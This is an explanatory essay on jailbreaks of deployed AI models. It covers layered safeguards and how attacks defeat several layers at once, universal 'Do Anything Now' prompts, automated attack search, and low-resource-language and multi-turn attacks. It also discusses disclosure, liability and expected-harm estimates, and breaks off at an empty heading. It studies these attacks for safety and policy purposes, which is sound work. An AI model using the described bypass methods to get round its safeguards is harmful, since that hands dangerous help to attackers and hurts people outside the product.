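# Jailbreaks as a Public Safety Concern, and the Testing and Disclosure of Attacks on Deployed AI Models

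## What a jailbreak is and what protects a deployed model

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that bypasses its safeguards and gets it to provide help its developer wanted it to refuse. The word applies mainly to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn from vast collections of text, some of which contains dangerous information. Their developers want them to explain college chemistry and repair software, but to refuse when someone asks how to make a chemical weapon or break into a hospital's network.

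Users have shared jailbreaks since ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. In June 2026, after reports that researchers had jailbroken Claude Fable 5, a new model from Anthropic, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from accessing it, and Anthropic cut off public access. The order was the first use of export controls to restrict an AI model, according to the think tank CNAS in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026). People still argue over whether the danger justified the order, partly because they disagree about how much harm jailbreaks do and who should be told about new ones.

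As a harmless example, suppose a developer trains a chatbot never to give away the ending of a certain detective novel. When a user asks who the murderer is, the chatbot declines, but when the user rewords the request, it names the murderer. The model was the same in both attempts and had the answer each time. The developer's training had taught it to refuse some wordings of the question but had missed this one.

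Researchers use the word uplift for what an attacker can do with a model beyond what other available tools allow. A jailbreak like that one provides almost no uplift, since libraries already have the novel, but one that gets help with a pathogen could provide a lot.

### Prompt injection and retraining

People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injection. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material the model will read, and the person using the model is usually the victim. Group-IB, a security company, describes how hidden text in a customer's PDF could command an assistant summarizing it to email project notes to an outside address. In a jailbreak, the user attacks the model's own restrictions. Real Python's glossary entry *jailbreak* also distinguishes the two by what the attack targets.

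*International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025), an evidence review with advisers from 30 countries, uses "prompt injection" more broadly, for any input designed to circumvent safeguards, including jailbreaks. A statistic under that label may therefore be about jailbreaks or about prompt injection in the narrower sense.

Someone who can retrain a model does not need a jailbreak. Fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on new examples, can remove refusals altogether. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, one whose parameters (the numbers that determine its output) are free to download. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the techniques as basic and cheap. Whoever runs the model can also switch off any monitoring around it, and the developer cannot patch copies it does not host. Some researchers have tried to make models "unlearn"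 hazardous knowledge before release, but Bengio and colleagues cite work that reversed the unlearning with fewer than 100 training examples. Keeping hazardous text out of the training data seems to hold up better, though how well it works in practice is still unclear.

On the release of AI models built for biology, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) likewise concludes that monitoring, revoking access and screening outputs all depend on the developer still controlling the deployment. Jailbreaks in the strict sense therefore matter most for models that developers keep on their own servers.

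### The layers around a deployed model

A deployed system is the model and its safeguards as users encounter them. Safeguards are all the measures meant to stop misuse: refusal training, classifiers, access rules and monitoring. Each one lets some misuse through, so developers layer several, a strategy they call defense in depth. Bengio and colleagues compare the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice covers the holes in the one before it. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI describes its own protections in the same terms.

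Stacking layers of protection helps only to the extent that they fail separately. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) states this condition explicitly. The Forum is an industry body whose members build frontier models, the most capable ones. If, for example, each of three layers misses one attack in ten, and the misses are unrelated, one attack in a thousand gets through all three. If all three miss the same attacks because the same wording fools them, one in ten gets through, and two of the layers add nothing. Research has shown that an attack tailored to each layer can defeat several at once.

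Refusal training is the innermost layer. Developers train the model to imitate examples of good behavior, including refusals. Human raters, or another AI system using written principles, then compare the model's answers, and further training makes the preferred kinds of answer more likely. Developers may also attack their own model and train it to resist the attacks that worked. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the weakness is that this training changes the model's surface behavior but leaves its underlying capability intact. A request worded in an unfamiliar way can therefore still draw out the knowledge. Developers also struggle to specify the behavior they want precisely enough to cover every real use.

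The next layer is a classifier, a smaller AI system outside the model that checks requests or answers and blocks those it scores as harmful. An attacker then has to fool both systems with one attempt. Anthropic trains its classifiers on artificial examples, which it generates from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. The rules permit college chemistry homework, for example, but forbid the synthesis of the most tightly controlled chemicals. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier for requests and another that read each answer as the model produced it.

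That design could miss harmful answers that look innocent without the question. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports replacing the pair with a single classifier that reads both sides of an exchange. A check on the model's internal activity, which takes very little computation, now screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to stronger classifiers. The first version added 23.7% to the computation required and raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38%. The new one adds about 1%, and in a month of real traffic it refused 0.05% of harmless queries.

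Those false alarms limit how strict a classifier can be, because a stricter setting stops more attackers but also turns away more students and security engineers. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says that Anthropic deliberately accepted many more false alarms for that model. A classifier can also miss a harmful project that a user spreads over many ordinary-looking messages, and some classifiers cover only one subject. The UK AI Security Institute often found jailbreaks much more easily outside biological misuse, which is one of the best-defended areas, and it found that systems answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak.

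Access rules determine who can use a model and in what form. In June 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for a small number of trusted partners in defensive cybersecurity. Developers can also release a model in stages, block users in sanctioned countries, or require proof of identity before they unlock certain capabilities. People can get around such rules by disguising their location or using a stolen identity. A list of sanctioned countries is also at best a rough guide to who is dangerous, and a person with a genuine identity document can still have bad intentions. Strict checks also shut out people with honest reasons to stay anonymous.

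The last protection is monitoring after the fact, where a developer looks for patterns of use over time. A user who keeps returning to the same forbidden topic stands out even if no single message triggers a classifier. The developer can then close the account or train a new classifier against the technique, but the attacker may already have the answer. Developers also have to define abuse without invading customers' privacy or flagging legitimate research, which is hard in a field like virology. The Frontier Model Forum says outright refusals may make misuse less visible by pushing attackers to vary their methods, so a developer may sometimes learn more by watching an attacker than by refusing the requests.

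### Testing the model and testing the system

An attack that works on the bare model may fail against the product because a classifier blocks the model's answer. A good result for one product can also mislead, since another company's platform may offer the same model with different safeguards. For this reason, the research organization GovAI recommends in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* that developers report on each major deployment separately. GovAI also finds that current evaluations mostly cover model-level safeguards and omit some others, such as access controls and monitoring.

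*AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026), from the security nonprofit NTI, similarly distinguishes between evaluating the underlying model, the configured system and the set of safeguards, and notes that a finding about one may not support a conclusion about another. SecureBio, which assesses models for biological risk, asks developers for two versions of a model. One is as close as possible to what users will get, and only that version lets testers measure how hard the safeguards are to beat. The other has no safety filters or safety training, so it shows how much the model could do for an attacker who had beaten every safeguard.

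Red-teaming means attacking a system in good faith to find its weaknesses. The Frontier Model Forum notes that it differs from running a fixed list of test questions, because red-teamers try to defeat the safeguards and human attackers adapt as they go. A common score is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. The rate depends heavily on which requests the testers chose and which safeguards were switched on. It also does not measure danger directly, because an answer can break the developer's policy and still be wrong, or be useless to a novice. The UK AI Security Institute includes this caution with its own results.

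### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

A narrow jailbreak unlocks only one or a few specific behaviors, while a universal jailbreak is a single technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful tasks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, calls the universal kind a "reusable key". In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about attack research at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies contrasts a model that once said something toxic with a method that repeatedly yields accurate, harmful information. The difference matters because serious harm usually takes more than one answer. Someone trying to build a weapon will have many questions, and a trick that works on only one of them won't get the rest answered.

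Testers do not agree on what makes a jailbreak "universal". CNAS requires the same added text to work across many different requests, potentially in unrelated fields. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* requires success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests within one field. Anthropic describes a universal jailbreak as one that unblocks an entire class of harmful behaviors, and it labels jailbreaks "minor" if they only get probably harmless requests past an overcautious classifier. An attack could meet FAR.AI's threshold and still fall well short of the cross-field jailbreak CNAS describes.

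### Why no developer claims full robustness

No one can write a complete rule for what a model should refuse, so the model learns a boundary between requests to answer and requests to refuse from examples. Classifiers learn theirs in much the same way. CNAS attributes the persistence of jailbreaks to this reliance on examples. The learned boundary only approximates the one the developer intended. Better training data improves the approximation, but people can phrase a request in practically endless ways, the examples cover only a small fraction of them, and no model generalizes perfectly to requests unlike those it has seen. Attackers look for requests that the developer wanted refused but that fall on the wrong side of the learned boundary. A developer can expand the boundary to cover these requests, but the model will then refuse more harmless ones too.

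Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes progress on worst-case robustness as slow. In data from Davies's team, more capable models are only slightly more robust, though Davies recalls that people once expected smarter models to recognize what an attacker was trying to do and decline. The large gains in that data have come from companies that invested in defenses such as separate classifiers.

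These gaps are not necessarily easy to find. A developer can increase the time, skill and money an attacker needs, and much of the practical debate about jailbreaks is over how much an attack requires and how much it should require.

### Early history

The first famous jailbreaks were prompts called "Do Anything Now", or DAN, which users began to share soon after ChatGPT's launch. A user with no special skill could copy the text into almost any request and get an answer, whether the subject was hacking, weapons or sexual content. This made DAN a universal jailbreak by any of the definitions above.

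In 2023 Zou and colleagues showed that a program could find attack text on open-weight models, and that some of this text also worked on commercial models whose parameters were secret. Keeping a model's internals secret was therefore not enough by itself to protect it. Anthropic built its first classifiers partly with such attacks in mind, and *Constitutional Classifiers* lists the 2023 attack among those that the answer-checking classifier mitigates. Attacks still transfer between models. In September 2026 CyberScoop's podcast *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* reported on jailbreaks that carried over from small open-weight models to frontier systems.

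Defenses have improved a good deal since then. The UK AI Security Institute broke one leading system's protections against biological misuse with ten minutes of expert work, but needed over seven hours to break those of another released six months later.

The DAN prompts spread publicly, so developers and would-be abusers could read them at the same time. Computer security has an older custom, coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the developer first, allows time for a fix, and then publishes. It works best alongside a safe harbor, a promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test a system in good faith under stated rules. For jailbreaks, that promise is often missing or unclear. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, point out that standard channels for reporting security flaws often exclude jailbreaks, and that probing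 a model for harmful output violates developers' usage policies. A researcher who reports a jailbreak may therefore have to admit to violating those policies.

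## The case for treating jailbreaks as a public safety problem

Barton-Cooper and Gleave object to these barriers because they consider testing safeguards, both before and after a model's release, a "critical matter of public safety". Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) had already made a similar case for protecting outsiders who test released systems in good faith, in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Neither group sets out its reasoning formally, but other researchers share most of the steps, which are roughly as follows.

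1. Deployed models have dangerous abilities. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the level of hacking ability that the company calls Critical. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra needs no step-by-step human direction to discover security flaws that nobody knew about and work out how to attack a wide range of well-defended targets through them, provided it has suitable tools and access.

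2. Safeguards stand between those abilities and a very large number of users. In November 2026 an OpenAI executive put ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). In the company's own tests of hacking-related jailbreaks, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The other layers of protection have to catch the rest.

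3. Anyone can copy a jailbreak at no cost, and it may work on several companies' models. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, point out that these attacks work through ordinary language rather than through a conventional software flaw, so they apply to a broad range of deployed systems.

4. The victims are often people who never used the product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of sexual images that someone makes of a person without consent. The person in the image had no say in how strong the safeguards were, and could not have avoided the harm by choosing a different chatbot.

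5. Attackers will look for jailbreaks whether or not researchers do. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram already trains its members in jailbreaking.

6. The public cannot know how strong the safeguards are unless someone attacks them. A model that refuses plainly worded requests may still give way under pressure. Maple and colleagues put the same harmful requests to eight open-weight models with and without jailbreaks, and the average share of unsafe answers rose from 11% to 19%. Requests about weapons of mass harm showed one of the largest increases.

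### Why test the deployed system

Supporters conclude from these premises that researchers should test attacks on the systems people use. The public depends on all of a product's safeguards together, and a test of the bare model covers only some of them. Test results also go out of date. In the talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre (2024) observed that developers keep training their models and updating the safeguards after release. A test from before the launch may therefore not describe the current system.

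The larger developers do a lot of this testing themselves, but there is also a case for outside testing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have a reason to understate the severity of a successful attack, because they like to advertise that a model withstood outside attack. A company's own team may also be too small and too similar in background to anticipate what users around the world will try. Companies do invite outside evaluators, but Longpre and colleagues see a conflict of interest when the company picks its own auditors. They quote a statement from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and other civil society groups that companies should not "assign and mark their own homework".

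Some people who build attacks stop short of this conclusion. The ethics statement of *Red-TTT* (2026) presents the paper's automated attack as a method for authorized safety testing and explicitly not as a tool for targeting deployed systems. *SoK* (2026) counts the broader public among those with a stake in jailbreak research, but its experiments use isolated or simulated environments and avoid unauthorized contact with deployed systems. These precautions keep the tests from hurting anyone, but they also mean the tests don't show whether the attacks would work on a real product. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders who attack the product itself often can't tell whether the model, a separate filter or the user interface stopped a request, and so may not know which part is weak.

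Testing an attack is also a separate decision from publishing it. A researcher can accept all six premises, test an attack on a live system, report it privately and never reveal the method. Justifying publication would require a stronger premise about attackers, that they would soon find the same jailbreak. That is plausible for a simple trick, but much less so for an attack like the one that took experts at the UK AI Security Institute over seven hours to develop.

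The case depends most on the premise that deployed models have dangerous abilities. Most of the other premises could be true of a chatbot instructed not to reveal the ending of a detective novel. It could have a billion users, its jailbreaks could spread for free, and people might have to attack it to find out how well its safeguards worked. None of this would make it a public safety problem. The abilities must also provide uplift, which is a stricter condition than doing well on a test. OpenAI defines its Critical threshold by what a model can do against well-defended targets. Meeting that threshold is good evidence of ability, but it does not measure how much more a particular criminal would achieve after a jailbreak.

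### Who bears the cost

Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality. A factory that pollutes a river pays for its fuel and labor but not for the fish it kills downstream, so it pollutes more than it would if it had to pay for the fish too. Many researchers think AI developers are in a similar position when people misuse their models.

*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) expresses the idea in a formula. If p is the probability of a security breach and L is the company's loss when one happens, the company expects to lose p × L. Other people's losses are e times the company's, so society's total expected loss is (1 + e) × p × L. The paper is about companies that deploy AI systems and suffer a breach, but the same arithmetic works for a developer whose model someone jailbreaks.

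Suppose a developer estimates a 10% chance of a serious misuse incident this year, which would cost it $10 million in lost business and legal fees and cost outsiders $90 million. The developer's expected loss is $1 million, and society's, including the developer's, is $10 million. A better classifier that cost $2 million and halved the chance of an incident would save the developer only $500,000, so the developer would have no financial reason to buy it. Society would still be better off if it did, because society's expected loss would fall by $5 million.

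Competition widens the gap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to a less careful rival, and that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Harm from a jailbreak can be all three. False alarms also discourage strict safeguards, because they annoy paying customers, who complain or leave, while most of the people the safeguards protect have never dealt with the company.

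Legal liability could close some of this gap. One article in Lawfare, a legal publication, argues that the threat of losing lawsuits can lead AI developers to adopt safer practices. There are several reasons to expect the effect to be limited:

- Victims may find it hard to win. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that US courts are unlikely to hold AI makers liable without proof of fault, at least if they see AI as socially useful. In that case, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), victims would have to show negligence in the company's testing, release, monitoring or safeguards.
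- A company cannot pay out more than it is worth, so beyond that point the size of a disaster makes no difference to its incentives. Another Lawfare article lists this "judgment-proof problem" among the causes of underinvestment in safety.
- The developer may pass the cost on. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) suggests that a liable model provider could charge higher fees to the businesses that build on its model.
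- Liability can discourage a company from looking for problems. Ramakrishnan (2026), in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, calls liability after the fact "in certain respects perverse" as a way to govern frontier AI, because society relies on the developers themselves to discover the risks. In the case of jailbreaks, Barton-Cooper and Gleave worry that a record of a reported flaw could later help plaintiffs prove negligence, which gives the company a reason not to acknowledge the report.

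The externality argument implies that developers will underinvest in preventing jailbreaks, but not by how much. Developers also lose when their safeguards fail, as Anthropic did when it had to withdraw Fable 5, and some spend heavily on prevention. FAR.AI's technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), suggests that incentives are only part of the explanation. Timm, Struppek and colleagues found that the cost of breaking frontier models varied by more than a hundredfold between companies. They say the weaker companies could have prevented the failures with publicly described methods that competitors already use. These companies face broadly similar markets and laws, so some of the difference must come from their own priorities or competence.

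### How much harm a jailbreak might do

A simple formula makes it easier to compare jailbreaks:

expected harm = people attempting serious misuse × share who get past the safeguards × share of those given real uplift × harm per case

The table below compares a narrow jailbreak that a handful of people keep secret with a universal one that somebody posts online. All its figures are invented. Both columns start from 1,000 people who attempt serious misuse in a year, fewer than one in a million of ChatGPT's weekly users.

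| | Secret narrow jailbreak | Public universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| People attempting serious misuse | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share who get past the safeguards | 0.5% | 40% |
| Share of those given real uplift | 2% | 10% |
| Harm per case | $10 million | $10 million |
| Expected harm in a year | $1 million | $400 million |

Five people get past the safeguards with the secret jailbreak. It works for only one kind of question, so it rarely helps them do anything new, and the expected number of harmful cases is 0.1. With the public jailbreak, 400 people get through, and 40 of them gain something they could not have got elsewhere. The expected harm is 400 times as high, mostly because more people have the technique and partly because it unlocks more.

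The comparison depends on how long each jailbreak works. If the developer notices the public one and blocks it after two weeks, and attempts are spread evenly over the year, the expected harm falls from $400 million to about $15 million. Nobody reports the secret one, so it may keep working all year. This is a large part of the case for telling developers quickly. Some evidence suggests that publicity shortens the time a jailbreak works, since Timm and colleagues expect exact prompts that circulate widely to become less effective as developers patch them.

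The result is just as sensitive to uplift. If only 0.1% of the people who get past the safeguards gain any real uplift, rather than 10%, the $400 million becomes $4 million. If none of them do, it becomes zero, no matter how many people have the jailbreak or how easily it works. Red-teaming mostly provides evidence about the share of people who get past the safeguards, so a high attack success rate helps estimate that factor but not the others.

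Harm per case is an average, which can hide rare disasters. Suppose one case in 10,000 led to a catastrophe costing $100 billion. That would add $10 million to the average and double the expected harm in both columns. This is why people who worry most about jailbreaks tend to focus on biological weapons and large cyberattacks, even though fraud is far more common.

### The weakest link

A product's safeguards may be strong in some places and weak in others, and an attacker can choose where to attack. The best-known example is language. Developers have much more safety training data in English than in low-resource languages, meaning those with little written material online.

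In the 2023 paper *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach tested 520 harmful requests on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, in English and twelve other languages. Fewer than 1% of the English requests succeeded, but 79% of the requests succeeded in at least one of four low-resource languages. The most effective single language had a success rate of 53%, so an attacker would have to try several languages to reach 79%.

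Yong and colleagues concluded from their work on GPT-4 that poor coverage of a language, once a disadvantage mainly for its speakers, had become a risk to everyone because free translation tools let anyone exploit the gap. Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, make the same point, describing the security of language models as only as strong as its weakest link. Speakers of these languages are still at a disadvantage. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes attackers who exploit the gap on purpose from ordinary speakers who come across harmful answers by accident. Yong and colleagues put the number of people who speak low-resource languages at about 1.2 billion.

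Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, tested seven commercial models in Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu, and found that translating a single request had mostly stopped working as a jailbreak. Only one model, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time. In 2023, researchers using the same collection of requests had obtained harmful answers from GPT-3.5 for 83% of those in Kiswahili. Longer conversations still often succeeded, but they did so in English too, at rates between 53% and 84%. The samples were small, with 47 single requests and 55 conversations, and the models were already old when the paper appeared.

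Marx and Dunaiski also found that some of the apparent safety in isiXhosa and isiZulu came from bad machine translation. When native speakers corrected the requests and held the conversations themselves, the attacks' success rate rose by about 12 percentage points in each language. A test that relies on automatic translation can therefore make a safeguard look stronger than it is. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a literature review, still finds that models are consistently weaker in these languages, so developers have probably narrowed the gap but not closed it.

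Timm and colleagues warn that terrorists who encounter strong safeguards on one model could "shop around" for another. In July 2026 they estimated that their automated search could find a universal jailbreak for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 for about $58. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A model with weaker safeguards endangers the public only if it is capable enough to help an attacker, but where it is, other developers' safeguards protect the public less than they appear to. No single developer can fix this by improving its own product, and customers who see only their own chatbot cannot notice the problem.

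Weak links are also a reason to want many different testers. A developer tends to test where it already has data and staff, which is probably where its defenses are strongest. Academics at Brown University, outside OpenAI, reported the language gap in GPT-4.

### The reasons researchers give

Papers that introduce new jailbreaks usually say little about premises and probabilities. They tend to justify the work in a paragraph or two near the end, often with the same few reasons.

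The most common justification for this work is that it raises awareness. Lent and colleagues report that researchers on the security of language systems generally accept this. Whether it is a good justification depends on who learns what. By 2026 every major developer knew that jailbreaks existed, so they learn little from one more example of a familiar kind. They learned more from the language research, which revealed a whole category of weakness that their tests had largely missed. That weakness later shrank, although nobody has shown that the papers caused the improvement.

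Researchers can also raise awareness with less detail than they sometimes assume. Maple and colleagues reported how far safety fell under attack but withheld the prompts. *David vs. Goliath* (2026) argues that finding gaps lets developers fill them before anyone exploits them. This justification is more demanding because it holds only if the developer hears about the gap and acts on it. In the paper's impact statement, the researchers accordingly describe plans to coordinate with model providers and say they are withholding the specific attacks that worked on commercial services.

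Another reason is that weaknesses are better fixed before models become more capable. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues, 2025) said it was essential to solve these problems while language models were "not yet sufficiently capable" of carrying out harmful instructions in extremely harmful ways. This was sensible advice in 2025, but since the release of GPT-6 Astra, models are no longer so limited, at least in cybersecurity. Repairs are therefore more urgent, and the argument for relaxed publication is weaker, because a mistake now exposes a more dangerous model. The advice also assumes that current repairs will protect future models. The decline of simple translation attacks suggests that some do, but attacks using longer conversations succeeded in the same study, which shows how vulnerable a model can remain after a repair.

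The third common reason is that the attack adds little to what already exists. Broomfield and colleagues note that people can already use other jailbreaks, uncensored models or fine-tuning, and that their own attacks are no more powerful. *Blind Compliance* (2026) argues that jailbreaks circulate freely among enthusiasts but are little studied elsewhere, so a paper about them helps security researchers more than attackers.

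This may be true of a particular paper, but an attack that is "already public" may still be hard to use. An idea described in an academic paper is harder to use than a program that runs it. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), which turns published attacks into working code so that researchers can compare them, acknowledges that this may make misuse easier. Old prompts also stop working, and a paper that revives one makes it usable again, even if the underlying idea is years old.

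The defense that revealing one more jailbreak makes no difference is hard to reconcile with the claim that jailbreaks are a grave danger. A researcher can't easily argue that a discovery is important to defenders while denying that it would help attackers. If working jailbreaks are so plentiful that one more makes no difference, then fixing the one in the paper makes little difference either. If they are scarce enough for a single fix to protect the public, then revealing a new one could harm the public.

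The two claims can both be true, because a hundred known jailbreaks could be dangerous together even if the next one adds almost nothing. If so, the research is valuable when it produces defenses that stop many attacks at once, and the case for a paper that supplies only another attack is weak. Broomfield and colleagues can defend their work on these grounds, since they also propose a new guardrail.

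The risk from a jailbreak also depends on which model it works on. Another jailbreak for a model that anyone can break for $58 gives attackers very little. A universal jailbreak for a model that has resisted a thousand automated attempts could give them a great deal, particularly if the uncensored alternatives are less capable. Researchers who attack the best-defended systems produce the most valuable findings for developers, but they also have the weakest grounds for claiming that their work gives attackers nothing new.

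## The case that most jailbreaks and jailbreak papers matter little

Some researchers who study attacks on AI models think that few jailbreak papers are worth writing. Other people argue that few jailbreaks do much harm. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the other, because a scientifically uninteresting paper can still describe a jailbreak that helps criminals.

### Papers about a known weakness

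In *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025), Rando, then at ETH Zurich, criticizes jailbreak research by comparing it to the ImageNet competition, in which teams spent years trying to beat each other's scores on one collection of labeled photographs. The first jailbreak papers were useful because they showed that rewording a request could get a model to answer what it had been trained to refuse. Later ones found new ways to automate attacks, such as having one language model write jailbreaks for another. Since then, in Rando's view, most papers have only added a few points to the attack success rate on models that researchers already knew how to break. He notes that researchers still test defenses with the automated attack that Zou and colleagues published in 2023, not with its slightly stronger successors.

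Rando thinks research on buffer overflows, an older part of computer security, handled this better. A buffer overflow happens when a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold, and the excess overwrites adjacent memory. An attacker who controls the excess may be able to take over the program. After the classic paper on the technique, "Smashing the Stack for Fun and Profit", the influential work either found a fundamentally different way to exploit the flaw or defended against it, for example by putting a marker value in memory to reveal tampering. Academics did not write hundreds of papers that each reported another overflow.

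The comparison works well for academic papers, but it doesn't show that individual flaws are unimportant. People kept finding overflows in particular products, and vendors still had to fix them. Likewise, a prompt that currently breaks a popular chatbot may deserve a bug report even if it doesn't deserve a conference paper. Jailbreak researchers also have more reason to keep attacking than overflow researchers did. Engineers understood what caused an overflow and could correct the faulty code, but nobody knows how to do the same for a language model. Attacking the model again is one of the few ways to find out whether a repair worked.

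Rando offers these tests for a paper at a major conference:

- It should break something that people claim is robust. The developer should have trained the model to resist jailbreaks, and the requests should violate the policy behind that training. Otherwise the result may not apply to any other system.
- It should not vary a known weakness. Researchers already know that fictional scenarios can get past a model's training, so a new scenario adds little. Neither does a small change that defeats the latest patch, since patches don't repair the underlying weakness.
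- It should explore new kinds of systems or threats, such as models that handle images as well as text, or agents that act on a user's behalf.

The research on translated requests shows where these tests work and where they are too strict. Yong and colleagues would pass, because they found a whole category of requests that GPT-4's safety training failed to cover. Marx and Dunaiski would probably fail, because they tried a three-year-old idea on models that were already old. Yet they made a useful discovery that a search for new weaknesses would have missed, which is that translating a single request had mostly stopped working. Rando himself calls jailbreaks a tool for evaluating safeguards, and it makes sense to repeat an evaluation when the system has changed.

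Rando also records his colleagues' replies. Some said that impact is hard to judge in advance and that researchers are biased toward thinking their own paper is worth writing. He agrees, and suggests asking colleagues and outside reviewers about a project while it is still taking shape. Others said that incremental work draws people into the field and builds knowledge that may eventually lead to a breakthrough. He largely agrees, but would rather newcomers learned on problems where an extra researcher makes more difference.

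A third group told Rando that systems are getting harder to break. He accepts this too, but attributes most of the progress to the extra components around closed models. Data from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also suggest this. He worries that these components also make it harder for outsiders to work out which part of a system is blocking attacks.

### Attacks that are hard to score

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that even careful researchers will struggle to measure progress. They contrast jailbreaks with older research on fooling programs that label images. In that research, an attacker could typically change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, and succeeded if the program then mislabeled the image. Everyone could agree on whether an attack had succeeded, but after a decade researchers still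 hadn't solved the problem.

Jailbreak research has no formal definition of "harmful" and no set limits on the attacker, who can type anything, continue over many messages or, with some models, change the model itself. For example, someone who asks a model to repeat a harmful sentence has technically obtained harmful text, but has not found a weakness that matters.

The scoring is unreliable too. Researchers usually use another language model to judge whether each answer is harmful. Many of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless, and an attack may fool the judge as well as the target. A defense that uses the same judge internally gets a perfect score even if it lets harmful answers through, because it blocks everything the judge would mark as harmful. Human judges also have trouble, because someone without expertise can't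 tell whether instructions for a bomb would work.

These errors are about as large as the improvements that many papers report. Suppose a new attack raises the success rate on 200 requests from 60% to 65%, or ten more harmful answers. A judge that mislabels one answer in twenty will get about ten of the 200 wrong, so judging errors could account for the whole improvement. Another team may not be able to check the result, because developers often patch a reported attack without announcing it. If that team gets a lower score, it can't tell whether the original result was wrong or the system has changed.

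One of the paper's observations is partly out of date. In early 2025, human experts still found stronger attacks than programs did, which made a system's worst-case performance hard to measure. By July 2026, Timm and colleagues' automated search could break Grok 4.5 cheaply. But it failed against the best-defended models, and its failure does not prove that a human expert would fail too.

Rando and colleagues accept two reasons for studying jailbreaks and want researchers to state in each paper which one applies. If the aim is real-world security, an attack can be worth demonstrating when the potential harm is clear and immediate, even if nobody can measure that harm precisely. If the aim is scientific understanding, researchers should choose a problem narrow enough to define exactly, such as attacks that may add only a fixed amount of text to a request. A paper that raises a known attack's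 success rate by five points on a familiar model serves neither aim. The public safety case relies on the first reason, so someone can accept everything Rando and colleagues say about papers and still think jailbreaks are dangerous.

### What a jailbreak adds

The argument about harm depends on a jailbreak's marginal risk, which is the risk with the jailbreak minus the risk without it. Suppose someone who wants to break into a company's network has a 10% chance of succeeding with search engines, textbooks and the best model they can download, and an 11% chance with a jailbroken commercial model. The jailbreak adds one percentage point, even if the attacker got every instruction from the jailbroken model. The dispute over Claude Fable 5 involved a claim of this kind, that other models could already produce the same output.

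In *Jailbreaking*, Van hamme, a researcher at the Belgian university KU Leuven, writes that companies "do not care about jailbreaking" and that "we cannot (entirely) disagree". Van hamme argues that a successful jailbreak yields little that people can't find through search engines, textbooks or online communities, and that attackers prefer the easiest route. A jailbreak may stop working when the developer changes its defenses, whereas someone who downloads an open-weight model with its refusals already removed can use it indefinitely. The article is undated, but its newest references are from 2024, when models were much weaker.

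When a jailbreak gets a model to reveal a fact, it is fair to compare the model with search engines and textbooks. But if the model can explain why an attempt failed and carry out an attack by itself, which a textbook can't do, the relevant comparison is with other models.

How much a jailbreak adds also depends on who uses it. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. An organized group could rent suitable machines, so a jailbreak could add almost nothing for them. A novice might have to settle for a smaller model, but could still paste somebody else's jailbreak into a chatbot and gain a good deal from it.

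Van hamme expects the modest effect to be temporary, because a jailbreak will unlock actions as well as information as developers let models write software, make payments and send messages without supervision. That prediction has largely come true for hacking, where the best models can now carry out an entire attack on a simulated corporate network.

Open-weight models have improved along with frontier models. The security company Irregular tracks both with CyScenarioBench, a set of long hacking tasks. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on it, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Closed models began to solve some of the tasks in early 2026, and the open-weight Kimi K3, released in July, has now done so too. The closer open-weight models come to matching a frontier model, the less valuable a jailbreak of that model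 becomes.

### How far behind open-weight models are

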